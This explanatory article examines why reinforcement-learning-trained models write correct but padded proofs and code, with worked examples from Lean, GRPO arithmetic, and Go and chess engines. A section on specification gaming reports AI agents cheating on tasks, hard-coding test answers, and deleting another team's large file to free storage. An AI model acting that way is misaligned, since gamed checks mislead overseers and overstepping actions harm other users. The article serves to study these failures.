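# Correct but convoluted outputs from models trained by reinforcement learning

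## What a reward that checks only correctness leaves out

A correct but convoluted output is a solution that passes its check but is longer, more repetitive or harder to follow than it needs to be. Researchers have reported such outputs from language models that learned to solve mathematics problems, prove theorems or write code through reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error with a numerical reward. The usual explanation starts with the fact that a reward based only on correctness is the same for a short, clear solution as for a long, muddled one.

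### Training by trial and error

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible next token and picks one partly at random, so the same model will write different solutions to the same question. In reinforcement learning, developers use this variation by having the model write several solutions to a question, scoring each one, and adjusting the model's internal numbers to make the better-scoring solutions more probable and the others less so. They repeat this with new questions for thousands of steps. Methods that work this way are called policy gradient methods, where "policy" means the model's way of choosing what to write.

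The Chinese company DeepSeek described one such method in detail in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Each training step used 32 questions, and the model wrote 16 solutions to each. A program gave every solution a score *r*. The method, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), then compared each score with the others for the same question:

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group's scores) / standard deviation of the group's scores

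Suppose a right solution scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and 4 of the 16 solutions are right. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right solution gets an *A* of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training raises the probability of every token in the right solutions and lowers it for those in the wrong ones. If all 16 are right, every score equals the mean and the question contributes nothing to training, even if one solution is a tenth as long as another.

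Many developers add a KL penalty, a term that discourages the model from moving far from its starting version. DeepSeek gave it a very small weight and replaced the reference model with the latest version every 400 steps, which allows the model to move much further from the original.

### The verdict-only reward

A verdict-only reward depends only on whether the final result passes a check. *F-GRPO* (2026) represents it with one value for a correct output and a lower value for an incorrect one, typically 1 and either 0 or −1. This reward has three common forms.

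For mathematics questions with a definite result, DeepSeek had the model put its final answer in a box, and a simple rule compared that answer with the known one. The model's chain of thought, the text it wrote before the final answer, had no effect on this score. A separate format reward depended only on whether the model put that text between the right tags. For programming problems, DeepSeek ran the model's code against a fixed set of test cases.

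The third form uses Lean, a programming language in which people write mathematical proofs so that a computer can check every step. A Lean user normally builds a proof out of tactics, small commands that act on whatever remains to be proved. For example, one tactic splits a goal into two, and another solves a linear equation. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) explains that the tactics assemble a complete logical object in the background, and that a core program called the kernel verifies that this object is a proof of the stated theorem. The theorem-proving model described in *Seed-Prover* (2025), from the Chinese company ByteDance, receives a reward of 1 if it proves the formal statement and 0 otherwise.

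Lean can supply more than this one number. Kim and Yun (2026), in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, used its error reports to score failed proofs tactic by tactic, so that a model gets some credit for the sound steps before its first mistake. But these scores still measure only correctness, and every tactic in an accepted proof scores 1, whether or not the proof needed it.

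Developers have good reasons to use rewards that check only correctness. The obvious alternative is a neural network trained to grade solutions. DeepSeek avoided this for reasoning tasks because it had seen models learn to exploit the grader's errors during large training runs, and because retraining the grader takes a lot of computing power. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) describes a fixed checker as "not directly manipulable by the policy", meaning the model being trained. Developers also don't need people to write worked solutions or mark attempts by hand, because questions with known answers or theorems to prove are enough. The approach also works beyond mathematics and code. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a handbook, lists database look-ups and the result of a game among the things a program can verify.

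Lean can take a long time to check a single proof, so developers set a time limit. In *Learning Lean Feedback for Efficient Proof-Candidate Evaluation on GPUs* (2026), a training step for a mid-sized prover took about 1,050 seconds with a 60-second limit per proof and about 720 seconds with a 13-second limit. Under the shorter limit, some valid proofs ran out of time and earned no reward. The model trained with that limit proved 59.8% of test problems at the first attempt, compared with 62.4% for the model trained with the 60-second limit.

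Lean guarantees only that a proof establishes the theorem as someone typed it in. Lin, Tang and colleagues give an example from a standard test set in *Goedel-Prover-V2* (2025). A 1981 Olympiad problem asks for the value of a function at a particular point, but the Lean version asks only for a general relation that is a step towards finding it. A model can therefore earn full marks for solving an easier problem. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) points out similar gaps in tests for code. Earning the reward without doing what its designer wanted is called specification gaming. A long-winded proof of the right theorem doesn't count as specification gaming, because the designer asked for a correct proof and got one.

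### Two proofs of one small fact

*ProofOptimizer* (Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) presents a model for shortening Lean proofs. One problem in the paper is to show that *abc* = −56 for three numbers that satisfy 3*a* + *b* + *c* = −3, *a* + 3*b* + *c* = 9 and *a* + *b* + 3*c* = 19.

Goedel-Prover-V2, the prover that Lin and colleagues built, wrote a Lean proof of about thirty lines. Put into ordinary algebra, and slightly condensed, it goes like this:

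```
 1  We want b = a + 6.
 2  For that we want -a + b = 6.
 3  (a + 3b + c) - (3a + b + c) = 9 - (-3).
 4  So -2a + 2b = 12.
 5  So -a + b = 6.
 6  So b = a + 6.
 7  We want c = a + 11.
 8  For that we want -a + c = 11.
 9  (a + b + 3c) - (3a + b + c) = 19 - (-3).
10  So -2a + 2c = 22.
11  So -a + c = 11.
12  So c = a + 11.
13  Recall that 3a + b + c = -3.
14  So 3a + (a + 6) + (a + 11) = -3.
15  So 5a + 17 = -3.
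16  So a = -4.
17  So b = -4 + 6 = 2.
18  So c = -4 + 11 = 7.
19  We want abc = -56.
20  (-4)(2)(7) = -56.
```

Several of these lines do no work. Line 13 copies out an equation that the problem already gave, and line 19 announces the original goal as though it were a new one. Gu and colleagues' system cut the whole proof to three lines of Lean:

```
have : a = -4 := by linarith
subst_vars
nlinarith
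```

Gu and colleagues count 214 tokens in the first proof and 11 in the second. Lean accepts both, so a reward based only on its verdict is 1 for each. If a model wrote both proofs in the same group of samples, GRPO would also give them the same *A*.

The twenty-line proof, despite its padding, is more help than the second proof to a reader who wants to know why the product is −56. The second proof's first line states that *a* is −4 and leaves the justification to `linarith`, Lean's automatic solver for linear arithmetic. The second line substitutes that value. The third leaves the rest to `nlinarith`, a stronger solver that also tries multiplying facts together. The values of *b* and *c* appear nowhere, so the reader has to solve the equations.

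### Length, redundancy, readability and ease of checking

People tend to run these four properties together, and the example shows why they shouldn't.

Length is a count, usually of tokens. Redundancy is the part of a solution that someone could delete without breaking it. A short proof can have more redundancy than a long proof of a hard theorem, which may have none. A program can find some of the redundancy in Lean proofs. Gu and colleagues used one that flags tactics that leave the proof state unchanged.

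Readability means that a person can follow the argument, so it depends on the reader. The three-line proof is readable to someone who can solve three linear equations at a glance.

Ease of checking is how much work it takes to confirm that the solution is right, which depends on who or what checks it. Lean can easily check steps that would baffle a person. But even for Lean, a shorter proof is not always easier to check. Gu and colleagues found several shortened proofs that took much longer to check than the originals, usually because a brief command to try every case had replaced a longer but faster argument.

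Legibility combines the last two properties. It is how easily a person or a weaker model can follow a solution and tell whether it is right. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) point out that earlier work defines the term inconsistently. They also give the example of a chain of thought that consists only of "the answer is 5", which is as short as possible and repeats nothing but contains no reasoning to follow.

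Their experiment put numbers on the difference. They collected about 84,000 chains of thought from 12 models on mathematics, science and logic questions. To measure usefulness to a weaker reader, they took chains that ended in correct answers, cut them off at various points, gave each beginning to a much smaller model, and recorded whether the smaller model could get to the right answer from there. These are the rankings of five of the models, with 1 as the best of 12:

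| Model | Shortness | Lack of repetition | Usefulness to a weaker model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| Magistral-Small | 2 | 4 | 12 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4 | 1 | 11 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 10 | 11 | 1 |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 12 | 7 | 2 |

OpenReasoning-32B wrote more than eight times as many tokens per question as Gemma-3-12B, and the small models got more out of its chains of reasoning. Roytburg and colleagues repeated the analysis using only the beginnings of chains, before the correct answer had appeared, and the ranking stayed much the same. This suggests that long chains don't score well only because they give the answer away early. What helps a small language model may not help a human reader, who gets bored and loses track of the argument. Still, the result shows that length can't be used as a proxy for legibility without further argument.

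*Ring-Zero* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) also grades chains of thought independently of whether the final answer is right. Its criteria are comprehensibility, token count, and how much a weaker model learns from training on the chains.

A reward that checks only correctness does not measure length, redundancy, readability or ease of checking, though people care about all of them. The usual benchmarks don't measure them either. *FormalRewardBench* (2026) notes that the standard metric in theorem proving is the share of problems for which at least one of several attempts passes, and that this does not measure the quality of the proof. A developer who watches only that metric could see a prover's score rise for months without noticing what its proofs look like.

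### The claim

Gu and colleagues put the connection between reward and style in its plainest form. Provers that have learned by reinforcement learning, they argue, produce correct but poor proofs because correctness is the only reward signal. They describe the results as "convoluted, bloated with redundant steps, or reliant on unnecessarily strong automation". (On the last of these counts, their own three-line proof looks worse than the one it replaced.)

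This is a causal claim, and a collection of ugly proofs is not enough to establish it. The first question is whether correctness was the only reward signal. It nearly was for the provers that Gu and colleagues discuss. ByteDance added a formatting penalty to encourage Seed-Prover to prove useful intermediate results before the main theorem. Lin and colleagues penalised long responses, but only those that came within about 4,000 tokens of a 24,000-token limit, and they counted the model's reasoning along with the proof. A proof twice as long as necessary would often have gone unpenalised. Time limits on checking also discourage slow proofs a little, since a proof that Lean can't check in time gets the same reward as a wrong one.

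AlphaProof, the Google DeepMind prover that Hubert and colleagues describe, is an exception because its reward was −1 for every tactic, explicitly to encourage short proofs. Where a proof split into subgoals, only the longest branch counted, so extra steps in the shorter branches were not penalized. If leaving length out of the reward makes proofs convoluted, a prover with this kind of penalty should write more concise proofs than an otherwise similar prover without one.

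There are other possible causes. Goedel-Prover-V2 began by imitating proofs from an earlier prover, DeepSeek-Prover-V2, and may have picked up its habits there. Some theorems may have no short proof that the model could find. The training algorithm can also contribute. Tang and colleagues report that standard methods such as GRPO often give disproportionate credit to longer outputs, which would lengthen solutions regardless of what the reward measured.

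The argument is also incomplete, because a reward that does not depend on length favours neither short proofs nor long ones. Something else must push the model towards long proofs.

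## What training does to a property the reward ignores

A reward that is the same for short and long solutions can still change how often a model writes each kind. Training makes a successful solution more probable as a whole, including features that had nothing to do with its success. If most of a model's correct solutions are long, long solutions get most of the reinforcement.

### Three solutions to one question

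Suppose a model can give only three responses to a question. It writes a short correct solution with probability 0.1, a long correct one with probability 0.3 and a wrong one with probability 0.6. Each response has an adjustable number called a logit. The softmax formula converts logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all three, so increasing one logit makes that response more probable and the others less so.

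Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, give the expected change in each logit under the basic policy gradient method. Apart from a constant step size, it is

*p*(*r* − *J*)

where *p* is the response's probability, *r* is its reward and *J* is the mean reward. If correct solutions earn 1 and wrong ones 0, *J* is 0.4.

| Response | *p* | *r* | *r* − *J* | Change in logit |
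|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, correct | 0.1 | 1 | +0.6 | +0.06 |
| Long, correct | 0.3 | 1 | +0.6 | +0.18 |
| Wrong | 0.6 | 0 | −0.4 | −0.24 |

The long solution's logit rises three times as much as the short one's, although both receive a reward of 1. This happens because the model learns only from its own samples. Each correct sample gets the same credit, but three times as many are long as short.

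Repeating the update in very small steps gives these probabilities:

| Accuracy | Short, correct | Long, correct | Wrong | Long ÷ short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% (start) | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 3 |
| 66% | 0.12 | 0.54 | 0.34 | 4.3 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 8 |
| 99% | 0.04 | 0.95 | 0.01 | 24 |

At first, both correct solutions become more likely and the wrong one becomes less likely. By 90% accuracy, the short solution's probability has fallen back to its starting value, and it keeps falling after that. These figures are averages, and real training is noisier. At the start, a group of 16 samples would contain no short solution about 19% of the time and no long solution about 0.3% of the time.

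A penalty on length would have to be large to reverse this. If the long solution receives *R* instead of 1, the mean reward is 0.1 + 0.3*R*. The long solution's logit then changes by 0.3(0.7*R* − 0.1) and the short one's by 0.1(0.9 − 0.3*R*). These changes are equal when *R* = 0.5, so at the first step the short solution gains on the long one only if the long one receives less than half as much reward. A 20% penalty would only slow the drift. By 90% accuracy this threshold has risen to about 0.71, because the mean reward is higher and a penalised solution's reward no longer exceeds it by much.

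Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, prove the general version of this result. When two outcomes earn the same above-average reward, training increases the lead of the more likely one. They conclude that any algorithm that maximises expected reward will end up with a narrow set of outcomes.

That conclusion is too strong. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) analyses the natural policy gradient, a variant that corrects for how strongly each logit affects the probabilities. It multiplies each response's probability by *e* to the power of (step size × advantage), then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. The advantage here is *r* − *J*, which is 0.6 for both correct solutions, so the method multiplies both probabilities by the same factor and their ratio stays at 3 to 1. As the wrong response disappears,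 the short solution's probability approaches 0.25 and the long one's approaches 0.75. The reward is the same as before, so the drift in the table comes from the update rule.

Language models are much more complicated than this example, since they build a solution token by token and the same internal numbers affect every question. But there is evidence of a similar effect in real training. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (Nguyen, La and colleagues, 2025) trained three small models on about 40,000 mathematics problems with a reward for correct answers. It reports that when a model could already solve a problem in several ways, training tended to reinforce the most probable correct solution. Accuracy on a single attempt rose throughout, but after about 300 steps the trained model solved a smaller share of the test problems at least once in 256 attempts than the original model did.

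*Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) calls this kind of narrowing "correct-solution mode collapse" and distinguishes it from ordinary learning, in which probability moves from wrong solutions to right ones. The paper measures it by the effective number of different correct solutions, which is *e* to the power of the entropy of their shares. If the short and long solutions count as different, that number falls from about 1.75 to 1.18 between the first and last rows of the table. The measure distinguishes only solutions that differ in meaning, so a model that moved from a concise version of an argument to a padded version of the same argument might show no collapse.

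Sinha and colleagues propose dividing each reward by how often its outcome appears in the group. In the example, the short solution's logit would then rise by 0.8 and the long one's by 0.4, and the two would end up equally common. To apply this to writing style, a developer would need to sort solutions by style. Even then, the method would aim for equal shares, so half of the solutions would still be long.

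Nothing in this process favours length itself. If the short solution had started at 0.3 and the long one at 0.1, by the same arithmetic training would have made the model more concise. So an explanation of convoluted output must also include a reason why long solutions start ahead of short ones or overtake them.

### Why long solutions may have an advantage

Models may learn to give convoluted correct outputs because these far outnumber the concise ones. Suppose a correct ten-line proof can be padded with any of 20 harmless lines, such as restatements of what the problem already gives. There are 220 ways to add one line and about 9.6 billion ways to add five. All of these proofs are correct, but only the original has no padding. If training moved a model at random among correct proofs, the model would almost certainly end up with a padded one.

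A model isn't equally likely to write every version of a proof, so the number of padded versions is a poor guide to how probable they are. But even a model that seldom pads at any one place can write mostly padded proofs. If it has a 10% chance of adding a harmless line at each of the 11 places where one could go, it will write the clean proof only 31% of the time.

Whether training would make this model's proofs longer depends on how the particular network generalises. At each of those 11 places, the model is nine times as likely to leave out the extra line as to add it. If it learned each choice separately, the rule that favours the more common option would, if anything, reduce the padding. If it learned a general habit of writing padded or unpadded proofs, the padded style would start with 69% of the probability and grow. Counting proofs can't settle which is closer to the truth, so it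 shows only that padding is a likely result of undirected drift, not that training pushes towards it.

Extra steps can also make a solution more likely to be right. Suppose a model writes briefly half the time and at length the other half, and is right in 50% of the brief attempts and 70% of the long ones. The mean reward is 0.6, so the long style has an average advantage of +0.1 and the brief style −0.1. Any sensible training method, including the natural policy gradient, will then favour the long style, even though the reward doesn't measure length.

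Some of that extra length is useful, and removing it would lower accuracy. But a single reward for the whole solution doesn't distinguish the useful steps from the rest. If a solution contains one line that catches an arithmetic error and five that repeat the question, GRPO gives the tokens in all six lines the same credit. Training would discourage the repeated lines only if the model also wrote versions without them and those succeeded more often.

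### What a KL penalty preserves

The KL penalty is often the main limit on how far training shifts a property the reward ignores. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) works out what this penalty does when the reward is either 0 or 1. Without the penalty, every way of dividing probability among correct outputs gets the same top score, so a model that always writes one particular correct solution does as well as a model that writes a thousand different ones.

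With the penalty, there is a single best distribution. Each output's probability is proportional to

*a*(*y*) × *e*^(*r*(*y*)/*β*)

where *a*(*y*) is the output's probability under the starting model, *r*(*y*) is its reward and *β* is the weight of the penalty. All correct outputs have the same reward, so they keep their original proportions. In the three-solution example, a *β* of 0.2 gives probabilities of about 0.25 for the short solution, 0.74 for the long one and 0.01 for the wrong one. That is the same 99% accuracy as in the last row of the table, but the short solution is six times as common.

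Dymetman argues that this result is fragile, because a real network usually can't represent the ideal distribution exactly, so training can only approximate it. In his example, three of five possible outputs are correct. One approximation is right 93% of the time and stays close to the original proportions among the correct outputs. Another is right 98% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on a single output. If *β* is small enough, the second one scores higher. Lowering *β* to gain accuracy can therefore bring back the narrowing that the penalty was supposed to prevent. Nguyen and colleagues found that KL penalties failed to stop this narrowing in their training runs.

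Some recent training recipes drop the KL penalty altogether. Each time DeepSeek replaced its reference model, any earlier drift became part of the new reference. Even an ideal KL penalty only preserves the starting model's properties, so if that model is long-winded, the penalty helps to keep it that way.

### When an omitted property must get worse

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) examines when leaving something out of an objective necessarily does harm. In its model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. An agent maximises a measurable proxy for what the person wants, but the proxy depends on only some of those attributes. The attributes draw on shared resources, so once these are used up, the agent can raise one attribute only by lowering another.

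Their first theorem is that if the agent's optimisation settles at some point, every omitted attribute will be at its lowest possible value. If one were above its minimum, the agent could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the proxy includes. That would improve the proxy, so the optimisation would not have settled.

The minimum might be tolerable, but the second theorem gives the conditions under which it is disastrous. For any level of utility *u*, however low, the person ends up with no more than *u* if some omitted attribute can fall far enough. This holds for every incomplete proxy exactly when, for each *u*, the set of feasible states with utility of at least *u* is compact (closed and bounded). Roughly, this condition means that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad.

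Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the squares of the four values must add up to no more than 100. If the four are equal, each can reach 5, for a total of 20. If the proxy includes only revenue and engagement, the agent does best by raising those two to about 7.1 each. Even if the other two could fall no lower than zero, the total would be only 14.1.

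This applies to the length of a solution when a model becomes more accurate by trying more cases and checking more results, because it is then giving up brevity for correctness, the kind of trade-off the theorem assumes. The theorem can't explain padding, such as a proof that states the same fact three times, because padding uses tokens and gains nothing. Under a tight token limit, padding would even take space from useful work, so an agent like the one in the theorem would cut it.

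The theorem fits readability better, at least when tokens are limited. Explaining a step takes tokens that the model could have used to find the next one, so optimising for correctness under a token limit could produce terse, cryptic solutions. But clear writing sometimes helps a model get the answer right, for example when it names an intermediate result and refers back to it correctly. In those cases readability and correctness rise together, and the theorem doesn't apply.

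Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that the agent can always raise the proxy's value by getting more of an attribute that the proxy includes. But a verdict-only reward can't go above 1, so once a model solves a type of problem every time, making its solutions less readable can't increase its reward. The theorem is therefore most relevant to problems that a model doesn't yet solve reliably.

To avoid the harm, they also suggest preventing the agent from changing the omitted attributes, which is hard when nobody has listed them. Another option is to update the proxy regularly, so that it always includes the attributes where a small improvement is worth most relative to the resources it uses. They prove that this works for small enough changes, provided that the agent doesn't waste resources. Adding a length penalty after noticing that solutions have become bloated is a similar kind of update.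 Their proof is a reason to keep checking other properties afterwards, because the one most in need of attention may have changed.

### Length that the reward pays for by accident

So far, the reward has not depended on length, but sometimes it does by accident. The usual example is training on human preferences. Raters pick the better of two answers, a second network called a reward model learns to predict their choices, and its predictions become the reward. If raters tend to choose the longer of two equally good answers, perhaps because it looks more thorough, the reward model will learn to give longer answers higher scores.

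The Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for such comparisons, shows how a mild bias becomes a reward. It sets the odds that raters prefer one answer to another at *e* to the power of the difference between the answers' scores. If raters choose the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time, the odds are 1.5 to 1 and the longer answer scores about 0.41 more. Under the natural policy gradient, the ratio of long to short answers would then grow at every step, even if long answers were rare to begin with. When the reward leaves length out, the same method keeps the ratio fixed. The developer therefore has to correct a biased reward, but has to add something to a reward that leaves length out.

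*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows that a small accidental reward can keep an agent from pursuing its intended goal. In the paper's main example, an agent can pursue a final goal for a large reward, but must then spend a very long time in a state that gives no reward. It can also stay at a halfway point that is useful only as a means to the goal. If the designer mistakenly gives that halfway point a twentieth of the goal's reward, the agent gets the most reward by staying there forever. This result depends on the agent collecting the small reward repeatedly. A rater who scores a whole answer once doesn't create quite the same situation, but a bonus for every reasoning step would come close.

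### Specification gaming

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated robot arm that earned its reward without doing the intended task. Researchers wanted the arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, so they rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm learned to flip the red block upside down, which raised the bottom face without stacking anything.

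Human ratings can be gamed too. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated hand that was supposed to grasp an object. Instead of grasping it, the hand learned to hover between the object and the camera, so that the person judging it thought it had succeeded. This is worse than winning a rater over with a long answer, which may still be correct.

Current AI agents cheat at very different rates. The security company Gray Swan publishes its test results in the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. As of early December 2026, the rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. It also describes an agent that had to free up space in shared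 file storage and deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using. So the tests cover harmful shortcuts as well as attempts to fool a checker.

The rate of cheating also depends heavily on the situation. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents based on six leading models. When he told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% did.

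### Is convoluted output a mild form of gaming?

There is a reasonable case that correct but convoluted output is a form of reward hacking. People who ask for a proof usually want one they can read, so a bloated proof meets the literal specification but misses part of the intention. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, by Skalse, Howe and colleagues, formally defines reward hacking as optimising an imperfect proxy in a way that leads to poor performance on the true reward, which seems to support this view. A proxy is unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward.

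By this standard, a verdict-only reward is hackable even when no response cheats, as in the three-solution example. Suppose a short correct solution there is worth 1 to the user and a long one only 0.3. As accuracy rises from 90% to 99%, the proxy rises too, but the average true value falls from about 0.34 to 0.32 because short solutions become rarer.

The definition is useful for judging whether a reward is good enough, but it gives one name to two failures that call for different responses. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from MIRI, a research institute that studies the risks of advanced AI, describes agents that hard-code solutions to the tests that check their work. A program like that passes without solving the problem, so its pass is misleading. By contrast, when Lean accepts a bloated proof of a correctly stated theorem, the theorem is proved, and the user can rely on the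 result even if the proof is unpleasant to read.

Hard-coded answers and long-winded code need mostly different remedies. Better hidden tests would catch a program with hard-coded answers, but not a long-winded program that works. A length penalty would discourage the long-winded program but might encourage hard-coding, since a list of memorised answers can be very short. Someone can often shorten a correct solution afterwards and rerun the same check, whereas a program that only reproduces the test answers has no working solution to simplify.

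This is a good reason to reserve the term "specification gaming" for cases where a model passes a check without doing the work the check was meant to verify. These cases are harder to identify when the check is weak. A convoluted program may pass every test because it works or because the tests miss its errors, and its convoluted code makes it harder for a reviewer to tell which.

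## Game engines that win slowly and evolved programs that swell

Wasteful but successful behaviour appeared years earlier in programs that play board games and in programs that researchers evolved through random variation and selection. These cases are easier to analyse than language models because the scoring rule is known exactly. They also show that a system can become wasteful without learning it from wasteful examples, since the chess program Leela Chess Zero learned from games against itself and evolved programs start as random code.

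### Winning at Go by half a point

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board, and whoever controls more of it at the end wins. The second player gets a bonus called komi, typically 7.5 points, so draws are impossible and the narrowest win is by half a point. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's leading players in 2016 and 2017, learned partly by playing against itself for a reward that depended only on who won. During a game, it searched possible continuations for the move most likely to win.

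*SAI* (Morandin, Amato and colleagues) notes that Go programs of this kind choose suboptimal moves when they are ahead and often win by a small margin. At a 2017 summit in Wuzhen, China, AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player Ke Jie by half a point. Andy Okun, who reported from the event, writes that this habit made AlphaGo's strength hard to measure. DeepMind had expressed the gap between versions of the program in handicap stones, the extra stones a weaker player puts on the board before the game. Professional players suspected that these figures might not carry over to humans. A version of AlphaGo that received three stones would start well ahead, play slackly and give its opponent many chances to catch up.

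A program that maximises its chance of winning should sometimes give up points. It should prefer a move that gives up three points and wins 99.2% of the time to one that keeps a ten-point lead and wins 99.0% of the time. But this doesn't explain all the slack moves. The professional player Michael Redmond often found that the winning side in AlphaGo's games against itself lost a point or two near the end without making its position any safer. By then nearly every reasonable move would win, so the moves' estimated chances of winning were practically equal, and tiny errors in the estimates could decide which one was played. Only a few of those moves keep every point, so an arbitrary choice will usually lose points.

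Morandin and colleagues explain why the obvious fix, rewarding the margin instead of the win, makes a program weaker. Suppose a safe move always wins by 0.5 points, while a gamble wins by 40.5 points 30% of the time and otherwise loses by 10.5. The gamble has an average margin of +4.8 points, so a program that maximises the margin would take it and lose 70% of its games.

Their own program, SAI, estimates its chance of winning for any number of bonus points *x*:

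chance of winning = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*β*(*α* + *x*)))

Here *α* is the expected lead and *β* measures how settled the game is. When SAI is ahead, it can average this chance over a range of imaginary point penalties, up to one that would make the game even. If *β* is 1 and SAI leads by 10 points, its chance of winning is 99.995% if it keeps the whole lead and 99.91% if it lets the lead slip to 7 points, so the two barely differ. Averaged over penalties from 0 to 10 points, the figures are 93% and 70%, so the search clearly favors keeping the points. Morandin and colleagues tried the method on a small 7 × 7 board.

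### KataGo's score term

Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, chose a more direct remedy for the open-source program KataGo. Its search maximises the expected value of

*u* = (1 for a win, −1 for a loss) + *c* × (2/π) × arctan((*x* − *x*₀)/*B*)

where *x* is the final margin, *B* is the width of the board and *x*₀ is the margin that the neural network expects when the search begins. Wu set *c* to 0.5 at first and lowered it to 0.4 and then 0.3 as training went on.

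The arctangent levels off for large margins, so the second term stays between −*c* and *c*. With *c* at 0.5, every win is worth more than 0.5 and every loss less than −0.5, whatever the score. In the earlier example, if *x*₀ is 0.5 and the board is 19 points wide, the safe move is worth 1.00 and the gamble about −0.41.

The bounded term does more than break ties, because KataGo compares averages over possible outcomes. One certain extra point near the expected margin adds about 0.017 to *u*, as much as raising the chance of winning by 0.8 percentage points. KataGo will therefore accept a slightly higher risk of losing in return for points, and the bound only limits how much.

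Wu also trained a version without the score term, and it learned less efficiently. His explanation is that when one side is winning easily, good and bad moves barely differ in their chance of winning, but a move that gains points would probably also be good in a closer game. The score term therefore lets the network learn more from such positions. The training data supported this explanation, as the search spread its preferences over more moves without the term. The comparison stopped at expert amateur level, and Wu warned that some of his techniques might need changing in longer runs.

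The score term is now part of KataGo's normal play. KataGo's sample configuration file, *gtp_example.cfg*, gives a default weight of 1.0 to winning, 0.30 to a re-centred score term like Wu's and 0.10 to a second, static one. Even together, the score terms can't make a loss worth more than a win. The file also sets a slight incentive to play like a human at the end of the game, for instance by not wasting moves in territory KataGo already controls. Another default setting removes moves that only delay a defeat.

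### Shuffling in won chess endings

Chess has no winning margin, so a program with a won position mostly wastes time. Leela Chess Zero is an open-source program based on AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo that plays several games. It could reach a winning ending and then shuffle its pieces back and forth, because a win in 60 moves counted the same as a win in 10. The fifty-move rule limits this somewhat, since a player can claim a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move.

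In *Lc0 v0.25 has been released* (2020), Leela Chess Zero's developers announced a remedy, an additional neural network output called the moves-left head, which predicts how much longer the game will last. The original AlphaZero had no such output (Haque et al., 2021). The search can use the prediction to prefer shorter wins. The developers also planned to use it when generating training games, hoping the network would learn by itself to concentrate on purposeful moves.

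Two restrictions keep Leela's preference for short games from reducing how often it wins. Leela evaluates positions on a scale from −1 (lost) to 1 (won). When it is ahead, predicted game length has no effect below a threshold, which Leela Chess Zero's *Engine parameters* lists as 0.80 by default. Above that threshold, the bonus for a shorter win is at most 0.03, or 1.5 percentage points of winning probability if draws are ignored. The same term makes Leela prefer longer games when it is losing badly.

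Leela Chess Zero used the feature in a superfinal of the Top Chess Engine Championship, a leading tournament for chess programs. Its settings there included the 0.8 threshold and a bonus of 0.0027 for each move saved. At that rate, saving about 11 moves would reach a cap of 0.03.

There is little evidence on how the moves-left head affects playing strength. In the forum thread *Lc0 Game Length*, Richardson (2021) wrote that it did not appear to make Leela stronger but did tend to reduce its "trolling" in endgames. This is a user's impression, not a measurement, but it is plausible. Extra points in Go protect against later mistakes, so a program that collects them should also win more often. Finishing a won chess game sooner protects less, because the threshold limits the bonus to games that are already close to decided.

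### Programs that grow without improving

Genetic programming produces computer programs by a process modelled on natural selection. It starts with a population of small random programs, usually written as trees in which each branching point is an operation, such as addition, and each leaf is an input or a number. Each program gets a fitness score, which might measure how closely its outputs match a set of data. Fitter programs are more likely to become parents. Crossover makes a child by replacing a random branch of one parent with a branch from another, and mutation changes a single program at random. The cycle repeats, sometimes for hundreds of generations.

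In the early 1990s, researchers noticed that average program size often stayed level for a while and then rose sharply, with little or no improvement in fitness. They called this bloat. *Computational Complexity Analysis of Genetic Programming* (2018) follows Poli in defining it as "program growth without (significant) return in terms of fitness". Some growth is necessary, since the first random programs are usually too small to solve anything. The excess makes programs slower to run and harder to interpret.

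Much of an evolved program can be code that does nothing. In the program *x* + 0 × (a long expression), the long expression has no effect on the result. Such code can still help a program's descendants. If a program has 10 working nodes and no idle ones, a crossover that replaces the branch at a random node always changes working code. If the program also has 90 idle nodes inside an expression multiplied by zero, nine crossovers in ten change only idle code and produce a child that works as its parent did. Most changes to working code are harmful, so a larger share of the padded program's children will tend to be successful.

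*On The Nature Of The Phenotype In Tree Genetic Programming* (2024) points out that this protection can also leave a bloated population stuck, because changes that rarely affect the working code rarely improve it.

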